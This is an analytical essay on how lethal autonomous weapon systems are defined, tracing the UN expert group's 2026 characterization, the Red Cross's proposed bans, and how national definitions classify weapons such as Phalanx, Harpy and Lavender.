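The GGE works by consensus, so its members had to find wording that all these governments could accept. They adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to states the following week and said it had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the UN's meeting transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

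Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. The experts call the description a "working characterization" rather than a definition because they did not want it to settle the law. Sari's commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the adopted wording of the main sentence, which has four parts.

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | The sensor, computer and launcher can be in different places |
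| "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The system must be able to do all three |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | The system must be able to kill |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Earlier work by designers and programmers does not count as intervention |

Of the three sub-paragraphs that follow, (a) covers targets that people determine in advance, (b) covers the system's effects, and (c) allows states to change the characterization later.

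Delegates argued about lethality until the final week. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August, records that South Korea and Australia supported adding "lethal force" to the main sentence. Panama's delegate objected that a civilian might lose a limb and survive, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the text. Sub-paragraph (b) was the compromise. Australia and New Zealand understood it to mean that a system that can kill still meets the definition when someone uses it in a way that only injures people or damages property.

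### How "identify" disappeared and came back

Delegates spent even longer on the verbs. Sari traces them through successive drafts, which the Chair called the rolling text.

| Text | Functions the machine performs |
|---|---|
| 2019 conclusions | Identification, selection or engagement |
| 28 August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| 8 November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
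| 12 May 2025 | Select and engage |
| 5 September 2025 | Identify, select and engage, with a definition of identification |
| 18 December 2025 | Identify, select and engage, without that definition |
| 4 September 2026 | Capable of identifying, selecting and engaging |

If the functions listed in a definition are joined by "or", a system that only identifies targets could qualify. Fewer systems qualify if the functions are joined by "and", because the machine must then perform all of them.

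The Chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that "select" already covered it, since a machine normally has to identify a target before selecting it. Many delegations welcomed the shorter text because it left fewer loopholes. Others said that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and feared the new wording would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons the group was not discussing.

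Suppose the text covers only machines that identify, select and engage a target by themselves. A government could argue that its engineers had identified the target when they stored the signature of an enemy radar. By that argument, the machine would perform only two of the three functions, and the rules would not cover it.

In September 2025 the ICRC proposed bringing back the verb "identify" and closing this gap by defining identification as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a stored profile. Delegations discussed the proposal on the last day of that session (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). This was a change of position for the ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier.

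The December draft from the GGE on LAWS restored the verb but left out the definition. Instead, it stated that a system can still fit the characterization even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. It also included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

Some delegations complained that this sentence could apply to ordinary homing missiles. In March 2026 the Chair added an exclusion for attacks in which the people responsible choose the specific targets. By June the exclusion also covered a "group of targets" that those people had determined. This brought the UN text much closer to the American idea of a semi-autonomous weapon.

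### What the Chair put on record

A few hours before the report was adopted, the Chair read out the understandings on which the group had worked. The UN's automatic transcript shows that no delegation disputed them before the meeting was suspended.

Under the first understanding, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to use purpose or function instead, including India's suggestion to replace "can" with "designed to", but had not adopted them. A gun that can attack targets by itself is therefore not exempt just because its makers intended it for defence.

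On 31 August Czechia's delegate asked for wording that would not automatically cover air defences and active protection systems, which must respond within seconds. The delegate wanted the group to consider what people and machines do in a particular operation as well as how the system is built.

The Chair's other main understanding was that the exclusion for targets that people choose covers a specific group of targets but not a general category. If officers watch six lorries leave a depot and send a weapon after that convoy, they have determined a specific group, so the attack falls under the exclusion. If they set the weapon to attack any army lorry on the road that afternoon, they have set only a category. The weapon determines which lorries to attack, so it stays within the characterization.

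Several delegations thought "specific group of targets" was too loose. Bangladesh, Panama and others preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that people had chosen every member. The Chair refused, saying this would treat each member as an individual target and make the word "group" unnecessary. Mexico suggested deleting "group".

Under the Chair's version, a weapon could select which individual vehicle to hit without counting as an autonomous weapon. His example of a specific group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. A military formation can contain hundreds of vehicles spread over many kilometres, and a weapon sent against it might still select among them.

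Another problem is that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates, as Ireland's delegate pointed out. In the meantime, the six lorries may have unloaded their ammunition and picked up refugees. On 31 August the Chair proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement, to cover systems that lie dormant long after people have set their targets.

The two understandings are also in tension, because capability is a property of the weapon, while the exclusion depends on what people decided before a particular attack. A missile that can search for its own target could therefore fall outside the text when its crew picks a ship and inside it when they pick an area. That may be sensible for rules on use, but it is awkward for rules on development or export, which have to apply before anyone has planned an attack.

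### Sari's argument about selection

Sari thinks the dispute over verbs rests on a mistake, because selecting a target is a long process, not a single act. In NATO's version, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that forces may consider. Staff then look for candidates, gather intelligence on them and test it. Others confirm that each candidate is a lawful target and rank those that remain. Just before the attack, someone checks that the object in view is the approved target.

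People do most of the work of identifying and selecting targets, even when the weapon completes the attack alone. With Harpy, for example, people have already decided which types of radar to attack, and the drone only has to find one. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. It would be more useful to ask which tasks people completed before activation and which they left to the machine.

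Sari also found at least five meanings of "identify" in the experts' debates, ranging from noticing that an object was there to deciding that it was a lawful target. Just before the final session, the Lieber Institute published an article with Sari's advice to drop the word again and let "select" cover both steps, but the experts kept it.

The argument also affects attackers' legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether such an object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they have assessed. Officers can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not whether the vehicle a sensor detects an hour later is a launcher or a civilian van. If the weapon chooses its own target, only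 the weapon can make that last check, and it must do so after activation.

### What must a person settle before activation?

The ICRC reaches the opposite conclusion, that judgements about whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It therefore expects users to foresee every possible strike when they activate the weapon. It wants strict limits on target types, area and duration to make such foresight realistic.

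Sari replies that requiring people to make all the legal judgements before activation would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because nobody can confirm the actual target until afterwards. Yet the ICRC would allow some of these weapons under restrictions. It also wants attackers to keep gathering information while an attack is under way. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, the machine must be gathering some of that information.

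Sari is right that nobody can inspect an object that has not yet appeared. But the ICRC's approach can still work where users have good reason to believe that anything matching the profile will be a lawful target and that no civilians will be nearby. A short search of open sea during a naval battle might meet both conditions, but a search of a city would not. The disagreement matters most in cases between these two, where users know something about the area but cannot rule out civilians.

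Sari considers three ways to comply with the law after a weapon is activated. The weapon could return the decision to a person, but this would slow it down and defeat much of its purpose. It could make the legal assessments itself, but current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could call off any attack that might harm civilians or their property. This last option would impose restrictions much like the ICRC's, except that software would have to detect when they applied.

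### Did states agree on more than the words?

The main example in Sari's commentary on the adopted text, subtitled *Consensus Without Agreement?*, is the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in the final week. The Chair said that the simpler words had the same meaning. EJIL: Talk! explains why they may not. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Under the old wording, the station was not part of the weapon system. The new wording might include it because the station and the battery operate together.

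The problem grows when many sensors and computers share a network. One drone may find a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change between attacks, and equipment could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute. States might then have to give that equipment the legal review required for new weapons.

This could also blur the line between weapons and software that only recommends targets. Australia's delegate said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. That reading is reasonable, but it rests more on what delegates said they meant than on the words they adopted.

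Governments also interpreted the text differently. Before its adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that it created no new legal obligations and that its references to human control and judgment set no new standard. Türkiye also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A few days later, Russia welcomed the report while repeating that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria, by contrast, wanted the text to be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Its delegate regretted that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

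Delegates knew that consensus required some ambiguity. Ireland said it was futile to seek a watertight characterization before negotiations. On 3 September, Britain's delegate predicted that lawyers and engineers would have to work out what the principles meant, according to another UN transcript. The experts got governments that had used incompatible definitions in 2018 to share a basic description, but postponed the questions that decide which weapons it covers.

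### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their work and decide what to do next. Two proposals for the next stage appeared in October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

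By the middle of the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the subject. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists Israel as an opponent. Under the consensus rule, a majority could not overrule the opponents.

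On 21 November the conference accepted a two-year timetable like Schialer's, but not the commitment to a protocol. The mandate is only for an "instrument", which can mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

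The experts will recommend what form the text should take, and states will decide once the drafting is finished. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and a voluntary framework would create no new legal obligations.

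## Which of the cases count under each definition?

Phalanx and Harpy are autonomous weapons under the wording the UN experts adopted in September 2026, but not under Britain's 2011 definition or China's 2018 definition. In the table, a dagger (†) marks an answer that a government, organisation or author has given about the weapon or its general type. The other answers come from applying a definition's words to what is publicly known about the weapon. "Disputed" means the facts are uncertain or the definition's words support both answers.

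| Case | United States | Red Cross | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 | UN experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No † | Yes † | No | No | Disputed |
| CAPTOR | Disputed | Yes † | No | No | Yes |
| Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Yes † | Yes † | No | No | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes † | Yes † | No † | No | Yes |
| SGR-A1 | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Disputed |
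| Harpy | Yes † | Yes † | No | No | Yes |
| Brimstone in radar-only mode | Disputed | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Disputed |
| Terminal-guidance drone | No † | No | No | No | No |
| Lavender | No | No | No | No | No † |

Most of the daggers in the American column come from authors rather than the Pentagon. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Crootof (2015) quotes the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher as writing that the United States had operated Aegis and Patriot as "human-supervised" autonomous systems for many years. Crootof's own definition, which closely follows the American one, covers weapons capable of "independently selecting and engaging targets" based on conclusions drawn from the information they gather and their programmed limits. Crootof counts Phalanx as autonomous, and Harpy too, because whoever launches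 it does not know which radar it will hit. The Congressional Research Service classes fire-and-forget missiles aimed at "human-identified targets" as semi-autonomous, and a terminal-guidance drone works in much the same way.

The ICRC counts mines, close-in guns, some air-defence systems and some loitering munitions among autonomous weapons. British diplomats denied in 2018 that the Phalanx close-in gun qualified. Watts notes that a 2017 British doctrine paper, since withdrawn, had described it as "automated".

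Every answer in the British column is no, because all these machines follow rules without a human level of understanding. The British armed forces had not always used the word "autonomous" so strictly. A 2007 Royal Air Force publication, which Crootof quotes, called Brimstone "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". Under the definition the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2011, Brimstone was only automated.

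The Chinese column is based on the assumption that a weapon must have all five of China's characteristics to count. The anti-personnel mine comes closest, with four. It can kill, nobody controls it after a soldier has armed it, nobody can call off the explosion, and it injures whoever steps on it. It fails only because it can't learn. Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, can't learn either, and it attacks only radars.

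The UN experts' text covers Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx because, according to the Chair, a system's capabilities matter more than its purpose. All three can fire at piloted aircraft, so they can also kill people. Lavender is a harder case than its row of answers implies, because the phrase "operating together" is loose enough, EJIL: Talk! warns, to include supporting equipment. But a person still orders each strike that follows from Lavender's list, so the software and the aircraft together don't attack "without intervention by a human being". Australia's delegate also read the text as excluding such software.

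### Two weapons whose abilities are uncertain

Six of the ten disputed entries concern the SGR-A1 and the Kargu-2, and in both cases the doubt is about the machine.

Crootof accepted reports that the SGR-A1 had a mode that let it select and attack people without human involvement, and so classed it as an autonomous weapon that South Korea used semi-autonomously. If the company spokesman who denied this in 2010 was right, the gun can only raise an alarm and wait, and all three disputed entries should be "no". The later Super aEgis II would be an easier case, because its maker has described a mode in which it fires without real-time supervision.

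The UN panel said the Kargu-2 drones were programmed to attack without a data link, but the manufacturer denied this. The American and UN definitions depend on what a weapon can do, so examining the drone's software could settle whether it counts under them, even if nobody ever learned what happened in Libya. Proof that a pilot had steered every drone in Libya would not show that the Kargu-2 was unable to attack by itself.

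### Patriot in different modes

Suppose someone had to classify one of the Patriot batteries involved in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown at three moments: in semi-automatic mode, when a person approves each launch; in automatic mode with the launchers on standby; and in automatic mode with the launchers ready.

Under the American definition, the battery is an autonomous weapon each time, because it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention. It also counts each time under the UN text, which uses "capable". Crootof replaced the American "can" with "is capable of" because other writers kept treating supervised weapons as a separate kind. She compares them to a robot vacuum cleaner with one mode for cleaning a patch its owner has chosen and another for the whole room. The vacuum cleaner is still an autonomous robot even if its owner only ever uses it on single patches.

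The ICRC's definition describes weapons that "select and apply force", which could refer only to what a weapon is doing at the time. On that reading, the battery became an autonomous weapon only once the launchers were ready. In Hawley's account, the order to bring the launchers to "ready" would then have made the battery an autonomous weapon by accident.

A definition based on capability is more practical for rules on design and export, because inspectors can examine a weapon's software. A crew can change the weapon's mode in seconds and say afterwards that a person approved every shot. As Watts described, outsiders cannot verify the operator's role, which is a serious problem for a definition based on use but a smaller one for a definition based on capability. Rules on use still have to consider the mode, however, because a weapon's capability does not show whether anyone controlled a particular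 launch.

Crootof also treats a weapon as effectively autonomous unless the operator has time to judge what the target is, how important it is and what other harm the attack may do. An operator who must approve a shot within seconds may be no more than a "rubber stamp". Her list of autonomous weapons therefore includes C-RAM and Iron Dome, even though she describes both as needing an operator's approval. Patriot in semi-automatic mode might also count, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and very little information.

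The time test deals with a weakness in definitions that depend on whether an operator presses a button. But Crootof wanted a definition that gives a yes or no for each weapon, and she concedes that how much time is enough depends on the situation. The same Iron Dome battery could then be autonomous against a rocket fired from nearby and semi-autonomous against one fired from far away.

### A mine that fits the words

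An anti-personnel mine clearly meets every part of the American definition except perhaps the requirement that it "select" targets. A soldier activates it by arming it, and it attacks by exploding, with no operator intervening in between. If "select" means only "detect", as Heather Roff has suggested, a pressure plate clearly selects. If it means determining who is attacked, the plate does that too, since the mine kills the person who steps on it and not the person who walks past. The mine is outside the American policy only because the directive excludes mines by name.

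Crootof excludes ordinary landmines for a different reason. She calls them "automated" because they merely react to a trigger, while an autonomous weapon processes information and reaches a conclusion. A mine that used an algorithm to determine whether a child or a tank had set it off would be autonomous. But a spring can have the same effect without a computer. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg of pressure will not explode under a 30 kg child. Two mines could therefore kill and spare exactly the same people, yet only the one with software would count as autonomous. Crootof admits that critics could call this line arbitrary "with some justification".

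The UN text does not define "identifying", so it is unclear whether the anti-personnel mine counts. If the word means matching an object to a stored description, as the ICRC proposed in 2025, a mine's weight threshold might be a very crude description. If it means recognising what the object is, a pressure plate cannot do it.

CAPTOR meets the UN text more easily, because it compared sounds with stored signatures before releasing a torpedo that could sink a submarine and kill its crew. Whether the American directive covers it is unclear. The navy called CAPTOR a mine and laid it like one, so the directive's exclusion of mines appears to apply. But the directive also covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" (text annotated by Scharre, 2023), and CAPTOR's homing torpedo fits that description. Crootof counts mines of this type as autonomous because whoever lays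 them does not know which vessel they will attack.

The American argument that a CCW protocol already regulates mines is much more convincing for the anti-personnel mine than for CAPTOR, because the protocol covers mines on land but not anti-ship mines at sea. If a definition excluded all mines, weapons like CAPTOR would fall mainly under the Hague rules of 1907 and the general law of war.

### "That column of vehicles"

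Suppose an operator watching video from a reconnaissance drone sees eight army lorries on a road and tells an attack drone 20 km away to hit "that column of vehicles". The attack drone flies at 100 km/h, so it takes 12 minutes to arrive. By then, jamming has cut its radio link, so its software looks for lorries and attacks the one that best matches its target profile.

Under the American directive, this drone is semi-autonomous if the operator has selected a "specific target group" and the procedures make it likely that the drone will see only that group when it starts searching. The UN experts' exclusion for specific groups leads to the same result. The ICRC's definition probably covers the drone, because software matched a lorry to a profile and selected it without human help. The experts' drafts had excluded groups of targets since June, but the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW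 Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still praised their draft description as "workable and principled".

The lorries are moving at 40 km/h, so they will travel 8 km during the attack drone's flight. If the reconnaissance drone keeps updating their position until the last minute, the attack drone can search a short stretch of road and will probably find only the eight lorries. If the link fails at launch, the attack drone may have to search 8 km of road, or 16 km if the column could have turned back. Any other lorry on that road could match the profile.

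By then the operator's order amounts in practice to "a lorry somewhere on this road", which is a category and an area, so the UN experts' exclusion would no longer apply. It is less clear whether the American classification would change, because a semi-autonomous weapon need only be "intended" to engage the chosen targets, and a government could maintain that the operator meant the column all along. A better test is whether the drone carried anything that let it tell those eight lorries from others, since without that the operator's intention could not have guided its choice of target.

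The disputed entries for Brimstone raise the same question of whether the crew chose a specific target. The British crews in Libya had chosen a specific group, unlike a crew that only expects to find tanks in an area. Crootof could not establish whether operators programmed Brimstone to seek a particular target or a general type, and made her verdict depend on the answer. The UN text is also hard to apply because Brimstone is capable of attacking without a chosen group even when its crew has chosen one.

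Critics have long seen a loophole in the American directive, which sets no limit on how sophisticated a missile's search may be if its crew has chosen the group of targets in advance. Mark Gubrud, a member of a scientists' group that campaigns for arms control on robots, called it a loophole "The Terminator could walk through". That is an exaggeration, because the crew must still know of a particular group and take steps to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. But how strict the rule is depends on what counts as a "group".

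### Did autonomous weapons already exist in 2012?

*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) stated that "fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet", though technology was moving quickly towards them. Human Rights Watch (2014) repeated that they did not exist and described them as weapons that would fire "without meaningful human involvement". In 2015 Crootof argued that autonomous weapons were already in service, contrary to what she called a nearly universal consensus.

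Human Rights Watch and Crootof knew about much the same weapons. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2012 that some existing systems could "sense and attack targets with minimal human input", but considered them "better classified as automatic". It took the distinction between automatic and autonomous from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who defined an automatic robot as one that carries out a preset sequence in a structured environment, and an autonomous robot as one that uses its sensors to adjust to an open environment. Crootof objected that nobody can say what a structured environment is in a war, and that the same gun could be automatic in one place and autonomous in another.

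In an article, Schmitt and Thurnher, both opponents of a ban, wrote that no autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board". On the next page, they mentioned that the United States had operated Aegis and Patriot as supervised autonomous systems for years. The two statements are consistent only if the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes supervised ones.

Roff's data help to explain how careful people could reach opposite conclusions. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, Conn (2016) reports that Roff recorded about 20 capabilities for each of 284 weapons and combined them into three measures: whether a weapon could move by itself, identify targets, and set goals, plan and communicate. Most guided weapons did well on the first two, but few if any could set goals and plan. Someone who defines autonomy as finding targets will therefore count many weapons as autonomous,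 while someone who defines it as deciding what to do will count almost none.

Some facts were also disputed. Crootof wrote that Israel, Russia and South Korea reportedly had autonomous weapons patrolling their borders and bases, but the evidence was thin. She cited Israel's Guardium, an unmanned vehicle on the Gaza border, as possibly able to select and attack targets, but according to a press account she also cited, it was more likely to alert a command centre than to open fire. The SGR-A1's automatic mode remains unconfirmed. Her best examples, such as Phalanx, Harpy and the torpedo-releasing mines, all attack missiles, aircraft, radars or vessels.

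Crootof was therefore right that armed forces already had weapons that selected and attacked targets by themselves. Human Rights Watch's statement is easier to defend if it refers only to machines that find and attack people without anyone's approval, since nobody had confirmed such an attack even by August 2026. But the term "fully autonomous weapons" did not make that limit clear.

The choice of definition affected the legal argument. Crootof reasoned that autonomous weapons could not be unlawful as a class if states were already using them lawfully and with little criticism. This works against the general claim of unlawfulness, but it does little to defend weapons aimed at people, because a record made up mainly of missiles and radars can't show whether a machine would recognise a wounded soldier. Crootof considered the problem of wounded soldiers a stronger legal objection than the usual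 one about civilians, and noted that it applied only to anti-personnel weapons.

### What a narrow definition leaves out

A ban on autonomous weapons under the British or Chinese definition would have let states keep every weapon in the table. For this reason, Crootof concluded that Britain's policy against such weapons had "minimal practical impact".

A narrow definition has some advantages. States may find it easier to give up a weapon that none of them has, and a ban can stop the weapon before armies depend on it. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before such weapons had come into general use. A ban using the Chinese definition could serve a similar purpose if engineers one day built a weapon that learned new ways to attack and could not be stopped, but it would do nothing about the kinds of mistake that have already killed people.

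Tsagas (2025), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that Britain refused to adopt an official definition partly because one could lead to legal instruments that restricted certain systems and so threatened national defence. This concern explains the dispute better than any technical uncertainty about how Phalanx works.

Tsagas proposes a much broader definition that would include software such as Lavender and Maven. It covers systems that militaries use for "identifying, selecting, targeting and/or attacking" a target without another agent's intervention. Because of the "and/or", a system can meet the definition without firing anything. Tsagas anticipates the objection that such a broad definition would make regulation unworkable, and answers that a definition is only the first step and that states can then decide which uses to control.

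That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves the difficult decisions to the rules. Banning every weapon that meets a wide definition would ban Phalanx and Patriot, and Crootof is surely right that states would not agree to give up such effective defences. States that adopt a wide definition therefore need to separate what they ban from what they merely regulate. Switzerland's delegate called this the "two-tier approach" in the final week of the UN experts' talks, according to the UN transcript.

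### Testing the definitions against the Red Cross's proposals

The ICRC proposed two rules that would draw this line. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and the rest would cover a gun whose camera recognises the human form.

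The other rule would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. An object can also become a military objective through its use, purpose or location, but then it may lose that status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying only civilians. A tank is much less likely to lose its military status.

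Applied to the cases, the two rules would have these results:

| Weapon and target | Result |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Banned, if mines count as autonomous weapons |
| Super aEgis II firing at people without approval | Banned |
| CAPTOR against submarines | Allowed |
| Patriot and Aegis against missiles and combat aircraft | Allowed |
| Phalanx against missiles | Allowed |
| Phalanx firing automatically at small boats | Doubtful, since many small boats are civilian |
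| Harpy against air-defence radars | Allowed |
| Brimstone against tanks | Allowed |
| Molniya choosing a propane tank at a petrol station | Prohibited |

"Allowed" here means only that the two rules would not forbid the weapon. Its users would still have to comply with the rest of the law.

The proposals separate accepted defences from sentry guns fairly well, and they do so without exempting "defensive" weapons, a category that a government could stretch. They would also have prohibited the attack in Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators believe, the drone was searching for propane tanks. A ban only on targeting people would not have prohibited that attack, because the drone was apparently not searching for people.

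Neither rule would have prevented the main air-defence accidents. The Patriot computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which is military by nature, and the crew of the Vincennes thought they were firing at an F-14. The proposals limit what a weapon may target, but they can't ensure that targets are identified correctly. They also don't remove the danger to people close to a lawful target, such as a radar's crew or people living nearby.

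Lawyers such as Crootof resist the ban on targeting people most strongly, because they think an automatic sentry gun might be lawful where there are no civilians. She cites Schmitt's example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at troops in the empty desert in 1991. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which forces could use an autonomous weapon against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender even where there are no civilians. It adds that armed groups might acquire or modify such weapons, and police forces might use them outside war, where the rules on killing are much stricter.

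The ICRC has the stronger argument about the battlefield, because wounded soldiers are likely to be where the fighting is. Its concern about police and armed groups is more of a prediction, but that concern supports banning development as well as use, which a rule limiting use to suitable surroundings could not do.

The same two proposals would have different effects under each definition. Under the British or Chinese definition, they would prohibit nothing in the table. Under the American one, they would cover the Super aEgis II but leave anti-personnel mines to other treaties. Under Tsagas's, they would extend to Lavender, because its target profiles represent people. The ban would then forbid the software even if analysts spent a day checking each name, so it would no longer be limited to machines that attack without human approval.

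The UN experts' description is broad enough for the two rules to matter, but their drafts moved away from both. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have had states restrict these weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. That wording was looser than the ICRC's, and the restriction was gone by August 2026. The draft also contained no specific ban on targeting people. The ICRC warned that these gaps significantly weakened the text, but considered it strong enough to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch took a similar view of the final report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

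On 3 December, less than two weeks after the Review Conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
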